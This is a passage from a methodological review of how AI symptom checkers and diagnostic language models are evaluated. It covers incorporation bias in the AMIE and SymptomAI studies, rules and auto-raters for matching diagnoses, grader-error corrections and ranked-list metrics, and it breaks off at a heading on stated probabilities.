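In the AMIE study, AMIE's own output could have influenced the reference diagnosis used to score it. Suppose a patient tells AMIE about a blocked nose and pain around the cheeks, and AMIE ranks bacterial sinusitis first. The clinic sends the transcript and AMIE's list to the doctor who will see the patient. The doctor reads them, finds nothing that contradicts sinusitis, and writes it in the notes. The patient recovers within two weeks, as they would from an ordinary cold. Eight weeks later, the three internists read the chart, find no reason to doubt the diagnosis, and record it as final. AMIE's first-ranked diagnosis is counted as correct, although the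 patient may only have had a cold. Blinding the internists doesn't prevent this, because AMIE's list had already influenced the notes they read.

The clinicians' surveys suggest that many of them used the transcript or summary of AMIE's chat. They returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits, and in 16 of these the clinician had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary. In about 25 of the other 44 visits (57%), the clinician thought the chat had definitely or probably changed what they did. This influence was intended and may well have been good for the patients, but it means that the reference diagnosis for those visits may not be independent of AMIE.

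The design partly limited AMIE's influence on the diagnosis. When a resident (a doctor still in training) saw the patient, only the resident received the transcript, not the supervising doctor who oversaw the final plan. But every patient had seen AMIE's suggestions and could repeat them during the visit, even to a doctor who had not read the transcript.

Brodeur and colleagues do not mention incorporation bias in their discussion or limitations. They describe the doctors' access to AMIE's transcript only as an advantage for the doctors in the comparison with AMIE. It may have been an advantage too, because a doctor who borrows a good idea from the list produces a better differential, but the borrowing also makes the reference diagnosis match the list.

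The list could most easily have biased the 35 presumptive diagnoses. If it had led doctors to diagnose five of these patients with a condition that AMIE had named but the patient did not have, AMIE's true accuracy would be 83 of 98 (85%) instead of 90%. We can't tell from the published figures whether the real number is zero or ten. The 46 test-confirmed cases are less vulnerable, because a list may prompt a doctor to order a throat swab but can't change the result. The range of 78–89% is therefore the more trustworthy estimate of AMIE's accuracy for a cautious reader, though it applies to a harder group of patients.

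To avoid the problem, an evaluator can ask the treating clinicians to write down a provisional diagnosis before they open the system's list. A stronger design is to withhold the list from a randomly chosen half of the clinicians and compare the system's accuracy between the two halves. An evaluator could also use the existing data to compare accuracy in the 16 visits where the clinician had not read the transcript with accuracy in the 44 where they had. These numbers are too small to settle the matter, but a very large difference would show.

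### What SymptomAI's participants reported

The SymptomAI researchers had no charts to review and relied on participants' own reports of their diagnoses. They collected these reports in two ways, each with a different source of error. Some participants already had a diagnosis when they opened the app and could report it in a survey after the chat. They had heard a professional explain their illness, so they may have mentioned the symptoms that mattered and left out the rest. Breda and colleagues acknowledge that some drew on years of experience with a chronic illness when describing their symptoms. Participants who had not yet seen a provider received a reminder two weeks later. They described their symptoms without a professional's explanation, but they read SymptomAI's list of possible diagnoses before they saw the doctor. They could mention the list at the appointment, or later confuse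 a diagnosis from the app with the doctor's. Breda and colleagues' summary for Google's research blog describes only this second group, which makes the study sound more purely prospective than it was. Anyone repeating the study should report accuracy separately for each group.

Of the 13,917 people who completed a conversation, 1,228 (8.8%) reported a diagnosis that passed the filters. Besides the filters on the conversations, a second Gemini prompt removed reported diagnoses that didn't name a condition, such as "yes, I was diagnosed".

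Breda and colleagues at one point call the 517 cases that clinicians examined a random sample, but they explain in their methods section that these were all the cases eligible when the clinicians began work. The difference could matter because the study ran from June to April. Infections vary with the season, so the first 517 cases may contain a different mix of illnesses from the rest.

The filters could remove empty answers but not garbled ones. For example, a participant who reports "poor sleep hygiene" may have misunderstood a diagnosis of insomnia, according to the instructions for the study's auto-rater. When Gemini sorted the 1,228 cases by type of illness, it classed 89 as "non-medical". That category includes genuine injuries, but also social problems, complaints too vague to classify and misplaced text.

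#### How plausible the clinicians found the diagnoses

Breda and colleagues also asked a clinician to judge each diagnosis that a participant reported. The clinician read the conversation, with SymptomAI's suggestions removed, and ranked three anonymous differentials. They next learned which differential was SymptomAI's, and then saw the reported diagnosis. They rated how appropriate that diagnosis was and how confident they were that the symptoms supported it. They also marked diagnoses that were clearly inappropriate, inconsistent with the history, too general or too specific.

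Asking clinicians how plausible they find the reported diagnosis is a sensible check that few evaluations make. But Breda and colleagues publish the answers only as a chart of averages, and their main accuracy comparison still uses all 517 cases, so readers can't tell how much SymptomAI's accuracy would change without the diagnoses that the clinicians doubted. The order of the steps is also a problem. Clinicians had already seen SymptomAI's list when they judged the reported diagnosis, and may have found a diagnosis more plausible because they had just read it there.

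Even an independent judgement of plausibility can't show whether the reference is wrong. In one conversation that Breda and colleagues reproduce, a participant mentioned a headache and about a year of fatigue. The reported diagnosis was Hashimoto's disease, in which the immune system attacks the thyroid. The clinician rated the conversation as poor because it didn't contain enough information to support that diagnosis. But the diagnosis may still be correct, since doctors usually confirm Hashimoto's with blood tests. An implausible reference can mean that the participant got the diagnosis wrong or that the interview found out too little, so dropping all such cases would leave a symptom checker's worst interviews out of the evaluation.

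Breda and colleagues used a separate survey of 1,509 people as a comparison. Participants rated from 1 to 10 how certain they were that the diagnosis was definitive, explained the rating, and said what kind of provider had made the diagnosis. An evaluator who depends on self-reports should ask the same questions, then check whether the system's accuracy differs for the diagnoses that people were sure of.

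#### Tests for selection bias

Breda and colleagues compared the people who supplied a usable diagnosis with the whole study population to check whether the accuracy figures were based on an unusual minority.

The differences between participants with a diagnosis and all participants were small. The share of people below any given age differed by at most 5.4 percentage points (Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic 0.054). Weight did not differ significantly. Women made up 76.9% of those with a diagnosis and 68.3% of all participants. For type of illness, Cramér's V, a measure of association from 0 to 1, was 0.167.

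Breda and colleagues also trained a model to predict who had reported a diagnosis. Given one person who had and one who hadn't, it picked the one who had 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They call this poor discrimination, which is fair because the model did only modestly better than chance.

The tests can only detect differences in what the researchers recorded. They leave out severity, access to a doctor, and ethnicity and education, which the Fitbit profiles did not give. The "type of illness" is also uncertain. Nobody knows what most of the 13,917 participants had, so the researchers used SymptomAI's own first suggestion. If SymptomAI tended to misdiagnose the people who never reported back, the comparison would contain the same errors.

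None of these tests would detect the most damaging kind of selection, in which people's decision to report back depends on whether the app was right. Suppose 1,000 users see a doctor, and SymptomAI's list was right for 600 of them and wrong for 400. People whose doctor agreed with the app may be more willing to report back, so suppose 12% of them do, compared with 8% of the others. That gives 72 reports in which the list was right and 32 in which it was wrong, for a measured accuracy of 69% when the true figure is 60%. The two groups could still have identical ages, weights and illnesses. The bias could also run the other way, if people enjoy telling an app that it was wrong. The only good remedy is to follow up a random sample of participants persistently enough that nearly all of them answer.

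### How errors in the reference limit the score

Suppose 100 patients each have one true illness, and the reference diagnosis is wrong for 15 of them, the upper end of the estimate that Breda and colleagues cite. A system counts as correct if its first diagnosis matches the reference. Three hypothetical systems would score as follows.

| System | Cases where it names the true illness | Cases where it matches the reference |
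|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100 | 85 |
| Always repeats the reference clinician | 85 | 100 |
| Right 80% of the time, and never makes the clinician's mistakes | 80 | 68 |

If the clinician misdiagnoses 15 of 100 patients, a system that diagnoses every patient correctly can score no more than 85% against the clinician's diagnoses. A system that copies the clinician scores 100%, despite being wrong about those 15 patients. Incorporation bias is therefore worse than ordinary error in the reference, because it moves a system towards copying the clinician and raises its score without improving its diagnoses.

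The third system loses 12 points because it names the true illness for 12 of the 15 patients with a wrong reference and gets no credit for them. In this example, dividing 68% by 0.85 recovers the true accuracy of 80%. Applying this correction to a real score would be a mistake, because it works only if the system's errors are unrelated to the clinician's and never coincide with them. In practice, the same symptoms will often mislead both.

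The limit is higher when the system may offer five diagnoses, because a clinician's wrong answer is usually a reasonable one and a good list may well include it below the true illness. A perfect system whose list included the mistaken reference in 9 of the 15 cases would score 94%. The extra points come from the length of the list, and they make it harder to tell a perfect system from a good one.

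### When one diagnosis is the wrong standard

Even a correct reference diagnosis can be an unfair standard, because symptoms change as an illness develops and an interview records them on one day. Someone with a fever and a sore throat since yesterday might have influenza, a streptococcal infection, Covid-19 or glandular fever. If a blood test ten days later shows glandular fever, the patient had it all along, but ranking it fourth on the first day was not a mistake. In their blog post, Breda and colleagues note that some participants may have described their symptoms well before the more typical signs appeared, and that a reported diagnosis can itself change over time.

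Clinicians disagree even when they receive the same facts. Suppose a large group of them reads a transcript about pain under the ribs, and 60% name gallstones as the most likely cause, 30% an ulcer and 10% a strained muscle. If an evaluator picks one clinician at random and uses that person's first choice as the reference, a system does best by always answering "gallstones", which will match 60% of the time. A more skilled system could not do better, because it cannot predict which clinician the evaluator picked.

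Two clinicians picked at random from this group would agree only 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). The system would agree with a randomly picked clinician 60% of the time, without any information the clinicians lack, because it has learned to give the group's most common diagnosis. Before crediting a system with exceeding the agreement between clinicians, an evaluator should check whether always giving the majority diagnosis would also exceed it.

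These percentages are invented, because neither study reports how often its clinicians agreed on a differential. The SymptomAI study collected nearly all the data needed to calculate this. Two clinicians independently listed five diagnoses for each of the 517 conversations, and a third rated on a five-point scale how similar these lists and SymptomAI's were. Breda and colleagues are releasing the clinicians' evaluations along with the conversations, so a qualified researcher could count how often one clinician's first diagnosis appears among the other's five. Any accuracy figure based on clinicians' judgement should be reported with that number, because without it readers can't tell whether 70% is mediocre or close to the limit.

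If several diagnoses are reasonable, the evaluator can score the system against a reference differential, as Bean and colleagues did with the combined lists of four doctors. The doctors should see exactly what the system saw, with no later test results. The evaluator must also decide in advance how many doctors have to name a condition before it counts. If one is enough, each extra doctor can make the reference list longer and the test easier. If all must agree, the list may shrink to a single obvious answer and exclude a rare but dangerous condition that only one doctor considered.

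A study with follow-up can use both standards. It can compare the list with the final diagnosis to see whether the list contained what the patient turned out to have, and with the reference differential to see whether the list was sensible given the conversation. For the participant with Hashimoto's disease, a list of anaemia, depression, poor sleep and diabetes would fail by the first standard but might do quite well by the second. Doing well by the second still wouldn't mean the interview was good, because the doctors who wrote the reference differential would have had the same three short messages to work from.

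## Deciding whether two diagnoses match

Matching a system's list against the reference diagnosis is a measurement with its own error rate. In the AMIE clinic study, the result changes by eight percentage points depending on what counts as a match.

### How two names can differ

Synonyms and spelling differences are the easiest cases to judge. The instructions for SymptomAI's auto-rater cover abbreviations such as "OA" for osteoarthritis and typing errors such as "golfer elvow", neither of which clinicians would dispute.

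A match is harder to judge when one diagnosis is broader than the other. If the reference is lobar pneumonia, an infection that fills one lobe of a lung, and the system lists "pneumonia", it has found the illness but not its extent, which it could hardly have learned from a chat without an X-ray. If the reference is pneumonia and the system lists "lobar pneumonia", it has added a detail that nobody confirmed. An evaluator could reasonably accept both answers, or only one.

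Some pairs of diagnoses consist of a condition and its cause. If SymptomAI had listed "underactive thyroid" for the participant with Hashimoto's disease, it would have named the disease's usual consequence instead of the disease itself. A doctor who read that list would probably have ordered the right blood tests, but the two terms are not synonyms, because an underactive thyroid has other causes.

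A reference can also contain several conditions. When a participant reported "anxiety/depression", SymptomAI's auto-rater had to accept either condition and use whichever ranked higher on the list. That is sensible if the doctor hadn't decided between them, although it gives the system two chances to be right. The rule would work poorly for someone with both influenza and a bladder infection, because finding only one leaves the other untreated. An evaluator should score those two conditions as separate references.

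Bhatt and colleagues wrote a rule for such cases when they tested August. They accepted synonyms, different doctors' descriptions of the same condition, a more specific term than the reference, and a condition that directly causes the other. They rejected umbrella terms, less precise terms, and distinct diseases that share many symptoms, such as meningitis when the reference is a brain abscess. An earlier study had accepted all three, so the rule is fairly strict for the field.

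It still awards some points that the reference doesn't justify. If the reference is urethritis (an inflamed urethra), "gonorrhoea" counts as a match because gonorrhoea causes urethritis, even though chlamydia does too and the reference doesn't show which infection the patient had. Breda and colleagues are stricter. Their auto-rater may match a general term with a specific one only if the conversation supports the specific one, so "arthritis" matches arthritis of the neck only if the patient's trouble is clearly in the neck. The two studies can therefore score the same list of diagnoses differently.

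### Comparing text and codes

The simplest method is to compare the words, but models' wording varies too much for this to work. *H-DDx* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) asked 22 language models for five diagnoses on each of 730 synthetic cases. The cases covered at most 49 diseases, but the models' answers contained 4,905 different strings.

Codes remove much of this variety. ICD-10, the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, is the standard list that health services use for statistics and often for billing. Its four levels are chapters, sections, three-character codes and subtypes. For example, the chapter on respiratory diseases (J00–J99) includes the section "Influenza and pneumonia" (J09–J18), which includes the code J11 for influenza with an unidentified virus and its subtypes, such as J11.1. SNOMED CT is a much larger vocabulary, made for recording individual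 patients' care. It attaches synonyms to each concept and lets a concept have several parents, so viral pneumonia can be both a lung disease and a viral infection.

Free text still has to be translated into codes. Lim and colleagues used software that first retrieved the ICD-10 entries closest in meaning and then had a language model choose among them. On 101 diagnoses that clinicians had coded by hand, retrieval alone found the right code 71.3% of the time. Adding GPT-4o raised this to 93.1%, while the weakest of the four models tested reached 83.2%. All the remaining errors were correct at the next level up in the ICD-10 hierarchy. The software mapped the 4,905 diagnosis strings to 1,507 codes. Every system's answers went through the same table, so identical wording always got the same code, a consistency that neither clinicians nor language models achieve.

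It is hard to decide at which level two diagnoses must agree. The table compares matching by a shared three-character code with matching by Bhatt and colleagues' rule. The pneumonia row applies their rule to the earlier example, and the other rows use their own pairs of diagnoses.

| Reference | Entry on the list | Same three-character code? | Match under the August rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adrenal insufficiency | Addison's disease | Yes (E27) | Yes, more specific |
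| Lobar pneumonia | Pneumonia | Yes (J18) | No, umbrella term |
| Urethritis | Gonorrhoea | No (N34, A54) | Yes, direct cause |
| Chronic bronchitis | Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | No (J42, J44) | No, umbrella term |
| Stroke | Transient ischaemic attack | No (I64, G45) | No, less precise |

The two methods disagree on two of the five pairs, and no choice of level would fix this. Moving up to the section would match pneumonia with every other kind of pneumonia, including those caused by a known bacterium, but also with influenza.

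Lim and colleagues give partial credit instead of choosing one level at which diagnoses must match. They add to each diagnosis all the levels above it in ICD-10 and measure how much the two sets overlap. Influenza (J11.1) and an unspecified viral pneumonia (J12.9) share a section and a chapter, which is two levels out of four. Influenza and migraine share none. This seems fairer than marking both pairs wrong, but ICD-10 doesn't always group diagnoses by how similar they are medically. It puts transient ischaemic attack (mini-stroke) in the chapter on the nervous system and stroke in the one on the circulation, so the pair gets no credit. Angina and a heart attack share a section and get half credit, although confusing them could be fatal.

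Scoring with partial credit also changed the models' ranking. MediPhi, a small medical model, rose from 20th in top-5 accuracy to 2nd, and Lim and colleagues conclude that ordinary scoring undervalues specialised models. That conclusion is too strong for the evidence, because MediPhi's rise could come from either of two changes. The new score gives partial credit, and it compares the model's list with a whole reference differential instead of a single diagnosis. All 22 models also scored between 0.289 and 0.367 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a small difference could move a model many places.

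### What clinicians count as close

Clinicians can recognize that a mini-stroke is close to a stroke even if the two are classified in different chapters, but they are expensive and they disagree with each other. To limit disagreement, studies usually have them grade closeness on the Bond/Graber scale. A list of possible diagnoses scores 5 if "the actual diagnosis was suggested in the differential" and 4 if it included "something very close, but not exact". Lower scores are for lists that contain something more loosely related or, at the bottom, nothing close.

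In the AMIE clinic study, the two raters worked separately and then settled their differences by discussion. Brodeur and colleagues report these scores for the 98 patients:

| Bond/Graber score | Patients | Accuracy if this score and all higher ones count |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 81.6% |
| 4 | 8 | 89.8% |
| 3 | 8 | 98.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 99.0% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |

The study's headline figure of 90% counts scores of 4 and 5, or 88 patients. Counting only exact inclusions gives 80 patients, or 82%. Both figures are defensible, since a symptom checker that lists "pneumonia" when the patient has lobar pneumonia has done as well as it can without an X-ray. But readers who see "included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases" will probably assume that the exact diagnosis was on the list for all 88 patients, and for eight of them it wasn't. The count of 55 correct first diagnoses for AMIE also allows near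 matches, so the number of exact ones could be anywhere from 47 to 55.

Another way to define "close" is by what would happen to the patient. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* (Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues, 2026) reuses judgements in which physicians accepted a diagnosis if it was specific enough, or close enough that appropriate treatment would begin without endangering the patient. "Metastatic pancreatic adenocarcinoma" therefore matched a soft tissue metastasis from that cancer. This is a good test for a near match because it is based on the patient's treatment and safety. It is weaker for symptom checkers because many minor illnesses have the same treatment, so a lenient rater could match many causes of a sore throat with each other.

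Two experienced physicians applied this written rule independently, without knowing which AI had produced each list, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed on 88.9% of their judgements, with a kappa of 0.76. These figures imply that they would have agreed on about 54% by chance, and that their actual agreement was roughly three quarters of the way from that level to 100%.

### Auto-raters

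An auto-rater can judge whether diagnoses match in place of clinicians for very little money, but its judgments depend heavily on its instructions. To get the accuracy figures that they compared with their own score, Lim and colleagues gave GPT-4o two disease names and asked whether the prediction was correct, yes or no. Though they used this common practice, they criticise it because the criteria are hidden inside the model and may change with the model or the wording of the prompt.

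SymptomAI's auto-rater, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had much fuller instructions. It read the conversation as well as the two diagnoses, wrote out its reasoning before deciding, gave the position of the match, and rated the ambiguity of the decision from 1 to 5. An evaluator can use such a rating to send doubtful cases to a clinician. The instructions contain at least one contradiction. Under one rule, an "unspecified viral or bacterial infection" is not a perfect match for a specific infection, but a later worked example matches that exact phrase with the common cold.

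Breda and colleagues checked the auto-rater on the 517 conversations for which a clinician had marked at least one entry on the list as "clinically identical". They report an F1 score of 0.918 and an AUC of 0.866. Neither number measures the size of the error in the accuracy figure, though both look reassuring.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is low if either is low. Precision is the share of the auto-rater's matches that the clinician also called a match, and recall is the share of the clinician's matches that the auto-rater found. F1 doesn't count correctly rejected lists, so even a poor grader can score well when most lists contain the diagnosis. If 70% of them do, a grader that always answers "match" has a precision of 0.70, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.82, which is the baseline for judging the auto-rater's 0.918.

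AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the grader ranks a randomly chosen true match above a randomly chosen non-match, with ties counting as half. The grader that always answers "match" gets 0.5, so AUC does detect it. For any grader that only answers yes or no, AUC is the average of sensitivity, the share of true matches it recognises, and specificity, the share of non-matches it recognises, so it doesn't show which of the two is low. A lenient grader with 95% sensitivity and 78% specificity has an AUC of about 0.87, as does a stricter one with 87% sensitivity and 86% specificity. If a system's true accuracy is 70%, its measured accuracy would be 73% with the lenient grader and 65% with the stricter one.

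SymptomAI's auto-rater erred mostly by accepting matches that the clinicians had rejected, which Breda and colleagues attribute to the known tendency of language models to be agreeable. The contradictory example in its instructions may also have contributed. When Breda and colleagues reviewed the disagreements, they found that many involved vague diagnoses that could be judged either way, and that in some the clinician had made a mistake. But reviewing disagreements can't reveal cases in which the clinician and the auto-rater made the same mistake.

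The clinician judgments used to check the auto-rater also had weaknesses. Only one clinician judged each case, and by that stage the clinicians knew which list was SymptomAI's, although Breda and colleagues describe them as blinded. Breda and colleagues also used the clinicians' annotations when developing the auto-rater, so its agreement with the clinicians may be somewhat higher than it would be on new cases.

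The auto-rater is still useful, since it probably makes fewer mistakes than a one-line prompt would and no team could have had clinicians grade everything. But Breda and colleagues treat it as "a source of truth", and it produced both the 72.6% accuracy for SymptomAI's conversations and the 77.7% for the separate survey. Figures like these are probably a few points too high.

### Scoring a diagnosis without a reference

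Hirosawa and colleagues tested a method that needs no matching at all. They gave a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the text of a case report up to the diagnosis, followed by the words "The final diagnosis is", and measured how predictable the model found each candidate diagnosis. The measure is conditional perplexity. For a diagnosis of N tokens (words or pieces of words),

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log P(token | case text and earlier tokens) )

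If the diagnosis has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.25 and 0.04, their geometric mean is 0.1 and the perplexity is 10. Perplexity is lower when the diagnosis is more expected.

The researchers measured the perplexity of 11,698 diagnoses that GPT-4, Bard and LLaMA2 had suggested for 392 published cases. The median was 43.3 for correct diagnoses and 133.3 for wrong ones, but the overlap was large and the AUC was only 0.666. A correct diagnosis had a lower perplexity than the average of the wrong ones on its list about nine times in ten, but a lower perplexity than all of them only about a quarter of the time.

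Ranking by perplexity would have put the correct diagnosis first in 82 of the 340 lists that contained it (24%). Guessing would do so about 10% of the time with ten entries on a list, so perplexity is somewhat informative. But GPT-4's own ordering was far better, with the correct diagnosis first in 214 of those lists (63%).

Perplexity also depends on wording. The pancreatic metastasis scored 12.2 under the name in the case report and 9.0 under the name that GPT-4 used, although the physicians had accepted the two names as equivalent. Hirosawa and colleagues advise against using the score alone to reorder or filter a list. It is even less suitable for grading, because it measures how expected a diagnosis sounds, and a symptom checker's wrong diagnosis can also sound very expected.

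### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

An evaluator who knows how often the grader errs in each direction can use simple arithmetic to correct the reported match rate for the average effect of those errors. Suppose a system's list contains the diagnosis in 70% of cases, and the grader recognises 95% of true matches and 75% of non-matches. Out of 1,000 cases, it accepts 665 of the 700 true matches and wrongly accepts 75 of the 300 non-matches, so it reports 740 matches, or 74%.

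To recover the true value, calculate

true accuracy = (reported accuracy + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.74 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.49 / 0.70 = 0.70. Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The formula becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, meaning the grader is barely better than guessing. With a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 50%, the denominator is 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the reported accuracy becomes an error of ten points in the corrected accuracy. The formula can also produce impossible values. If the grader with 75% specificity reported an accuracy of 20%, the corrected accuracy would be negative, which would show that the error rates don't apply to those cases.

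A small validation sample makes the estimate of true accuracy imprecise well before that. In the example, 100 validation cases would contain only about 30 non-matches, so the 95% confidence interval for a specificity of 75% would run from roughly 60% to 90%. With those two values, the formula gives a true accuracy of 62% or 75%. With 100 non-matches, which would require about 330 cases, the range narrows to 66–73%.

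Evaluators also have to measure a grader's error rates on whole lists, not just single entries. Suppose a grader compares the reference diagnosis with one entry at a time and wrongly accepts 5% of wrong entries. If its errors are independent, it will accept at least one entry on 23% of lists of five wrong entries (1 − 0.95⁵), and this rate rises with list length.

A grader that makes errors at the same rates for two systems shrinks the difference between them. In this example, a true gap of ten points would show up as seven. If the error rates differ, the grader can create a gap where there is none. Suppose two systems both have a true accuracy of 70%. One writes vague entries such as "viral or bacterial infection", and the grader recognises only 75% of its non-matches. The other writes precise entries, and the grader recognises 90%. The vague system will score 74% and the precise one 69.5%.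 Something similar could happen when a Gemini model grades both Gemini's lists and doctors' lists, as in SymptomAI, but the grader would have to be checked on each separately to show which it favours.

### A procedure for matching

1. **Write the rule before anyone sees a list.** It should say what happens with broader terms, narrower terms, causes, consequences and joint diagnoses, with an example of each. For near matches, it helps to ask whether the patient's next step would be the same.

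2. **Have two clinicians apply it independently.** They shouldn't know which system, or which doctor, wrote a list. Put all lists into the same plain format first, because a doctor's three terse entries are easy to tell from a chatbot's paragraphs. The clinicians should mark exact and near matches separately, so that readers can see both totals.

3. **Bring in a third clinician for disagreements.** Keep the first two verdicts and report how often they agreed, since discussion always ends in agreement and conceals how hard the decisions were.

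4. **Validate any auto-rater on new cases.** Give it the same written rule, and fix the model version and the prompt before the check starts. Draw the validation cases at random from the material it will grade, with enough from every system in the comparison, including the doctors if their lists are to be graded too. A check on tidy vignettes won't reveal how it handles "poor sleep hygiene" typed into a phone.

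5. **Report sensitivity and specificity for each system.** Give the raw accuracy and the corrected one, with a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the grader's error rates. If the corrected interval is too wide to be useful, have the clinicians grade more cases.

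## Scoring the ranked list

After the matching, the evaluator knows which entries in each case's list count as correct. A formula then turns all the lists into one number. Common formulas can rank the same two systems in opposite orders, so the evaluator should choose the formula before seeing any results.

For example, a 70-year-old with a new headache turns out to have giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause permanent blindness if not treated promptly. Clinicians who read only the interview agreed on a reference differential of four conditions: giant cell arteritis, tension-type headache, cervicogenic headache (pain that starts in the neck) and subdural haematoma (a bleed between the skull and the brain that can follow a minor knock on the head). Two symptom checkers return five diagnoses each. Entries in bold are in the reference differential.

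| Place | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **Tension-type headache** | **Giant cell arteritis** |
| 2 | Migraine | Trigeminal neuralgia |
| 3 | **Cervicogenic headache** | Migraine |
| 4 | Sinusitis | Sinusitis |
| 5 | **Giant cell arteritis** | Glaucoma |

The two lists score as follows.

| Measure | Question it answers | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | Is the true diagnosis first? | 0 | 1 |
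| Top-5 accuracy | Is it among the first five? | 1 | 1 |
| Reciprocal rank | How near the top is it? | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Precision | How much of the list is reasonable? | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Recall | How many of the reasonable conditions are on the list? | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| F1 | How good is the list on precision and recall together? | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Normalised discounted cumulative gain | Are the reasonable conditions near the top? | 0.74 | 0.39 |
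| Rank-biased overlap | Does the order resemble the clinicians' order? | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | How good are the stated probabilities? | 1.06 | 0.32 |

Neither system lists subdural haematoma, which can be fatal, and no row of the table shows this omission. Leaving it out lowers recall by exactly as much as leaving out tension-type headache.

### The place of the true diagnosis

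Top-k accuracy uses only r, the place of the true diagnosis on the list, and is the share of cases with r ≤ k. It is easy to explain, and if k is the number of diagnoses on the user's screen, it measures how often the true diagnosis appears there. But it ignores the order within the first k places, so top-5 accuracy can't distinguish A from B.

Mean reciprocal rank does take the order into account. For N cases,

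mean reciprocal rank = (1/N) × Σ (1/r)

A case scores zero if the true diagnosis is missing. System A scores 1/5 and System B scores 1.

The measure comes from research on search engines, where people usually stop at the first good result, and it suits medicine less well. Moving the true diagnosis from first place to second lowers the score by 0.5, while dropping it from fifth place off the list lowers the score by only 0.2. The second change is surely worse for the patient with giant cell arteritis, because nobody can act on a diagnosis that isn't on the list.

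### Agreement with the reference differential

Precision, recall and F1 compare the whole list with the reference differential, and the true diagnosis gets no special treatment.

precision = (entries that are in the reference) / (entries on the list)

recall = (entries that are in the reference) / (conditions in the reference)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, as it was for the auto-rater. System A has three reasonable entries out of five, and the reference has four conditions, so its precision is 3/5, its recall is 3/4 and its F1 is 0.67. System B has only one reasonable entry, the true diagnosis, so its F1 is 0.22.

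These measures became practical on a large scale when Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues (2022) released *DDXPlus*, a dataset of about 1.3 million synthetic patients, each with a true disease and a reference differential. They also trained two diagnostic programs, neither of them an LLM, that ask patients questions. They trained one version of each program to name the disease and another to reproduce the differential.

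A program can rank the correct disease first for nearly every patient and still produce a very poor differential. When one program, AARLC, was trained to name the disease, it ranked that disease first for 99.2% of patients, but its F1 was only 31.3%. Its precision was 99.2% and its recall 22.0%, roughly what a list with one correct entry would score against a reference of four or five conditions. When AARLC was trained on differentials instead, its F1 was 78.2%. The other program, BASD, had an F1 of 31.3% when trained to name the disease and 83.7% when trained on differentials.

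(Anyone who recalculates these figures should know that averaging F1 over patients gives a different result from combining the average precision and recall. For the first version of AARLC, the combination would give 36%, not 31%.)

One DDXPlus patient shows why an evaluator might prefer F1 to top-k accuracy. She is 79, smokes, and has chest pain that gets worse with exertion. Her true disease is a collapsed lung, but the reference differential ranks it last of seven, at 6% probability, behind angina, a heart attack and other conditions. A system that reproduced the reference exactly would have a perfect F1 but would fail on top-5 accuracy and get a reciprocal rank of 0.14. A doctor who commented on the case for Fansi Tchango and colleagues argued that scoring the differential encourages a system to ask about the heart, which any doctor would want it to do.

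The argument is good, but it assumes the reference differential is also good. In DDXPlus, a commercial rule-based program wrote the differentials, and the researchers discarded patients whose true disease it had not listed. Doctors had vetted the program, but F1 still mostly measures agreement with the program's output. The same is true of Lim and colleagues' ranking of language models, which used cases from DDXPlus.

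The evaluator also has to decide where a list ends. Fansi Tchango and colleagues removed every condition with a probability of 1% or less from both lists. That cut-off can't be applied to an LLM that gives no probabilities, so the evaluator should ask every system for the same number of diagnoses or set the same maximum for all of them.

### Credit for order

Discounted cumulative gain adds up the relevance of the entries and gives less credit to those further down. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) divides the total by the highest possible total, so that a perfect list scores 1:

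DCG = Σ relevance of entry i / log₂(i + 1)

nDCG = DCG / DCG of the ideal list

The first entry has a weight of 1, the second 0.63, the third 0.50, the fourth 0.43 and the fifth 0.39. If every condition in the reference has a relevance of 1, System A scores 1 + 0.50 + 0.39 = 1.89. An ideal list, with all four conditions at the top, would score 2.56, so A's nDCG is 1.89 / 2.56 = 0.74. System B scores 1, so its nDCG is 1 / 2.56 = 0.39.

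The winner here depends on the choice to give the conditions equal relevance. If the true diagnosis had three times the relevance of the other conditions, B would lead by 0.66 to 0.58. *CardioVascBench* (2026), a test on Chinese heart patients' records, gives most weight to the confirmed primary diagnosis and less to secondary ones. It also reports precision and recall separately, which is useful because an nDCG of 0.6 doesn't show what went wrong.

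Rank-biased overlap compares two ordered lists. At each depth d, it asks what share of the first d entries the two lists have in common, and it then averages these shares with more weight near the top. For lists cut off at depth D,

RBO = Σ pᵈ⁻¹ × (shared entries in the first d) / d, divided by Σ pᵈ⁻¹, with d running from 1 to D

The number p, between 0 and 1, is the probability that an imaginary reader goes on from each entry to the next. On average, this reader would read ten entries of a very long list with p = 0.9 and two entries with p = 0.5.

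Suppose the clinicians ranked the four headache conditions in the order given above, with giant cell arteritis first. System B also ranks it first, but none of B's other entries are on the clinicians' list, so its overlap at depths one to five is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. System A's overlap is 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 and 3/5. With p = 0.9, B scores 0.50 and A scores 0.43, and B would score higher with any other value of p.

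But if the clinicians didn't know the true diagnosis, they might well have put tension-type headache first, then cervicogenic headache, giant cell arteritis and subdural haematoma. Against that order A scores higher, 0.67 to 0.14, although neither system's list has changed. An evaluator who uses rank-biased overlap therefore needs clinicians to rank the reference diagnoses before they learn how the case ended. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) recommends judging every differential on what was known at the time.

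### Stated probabilities

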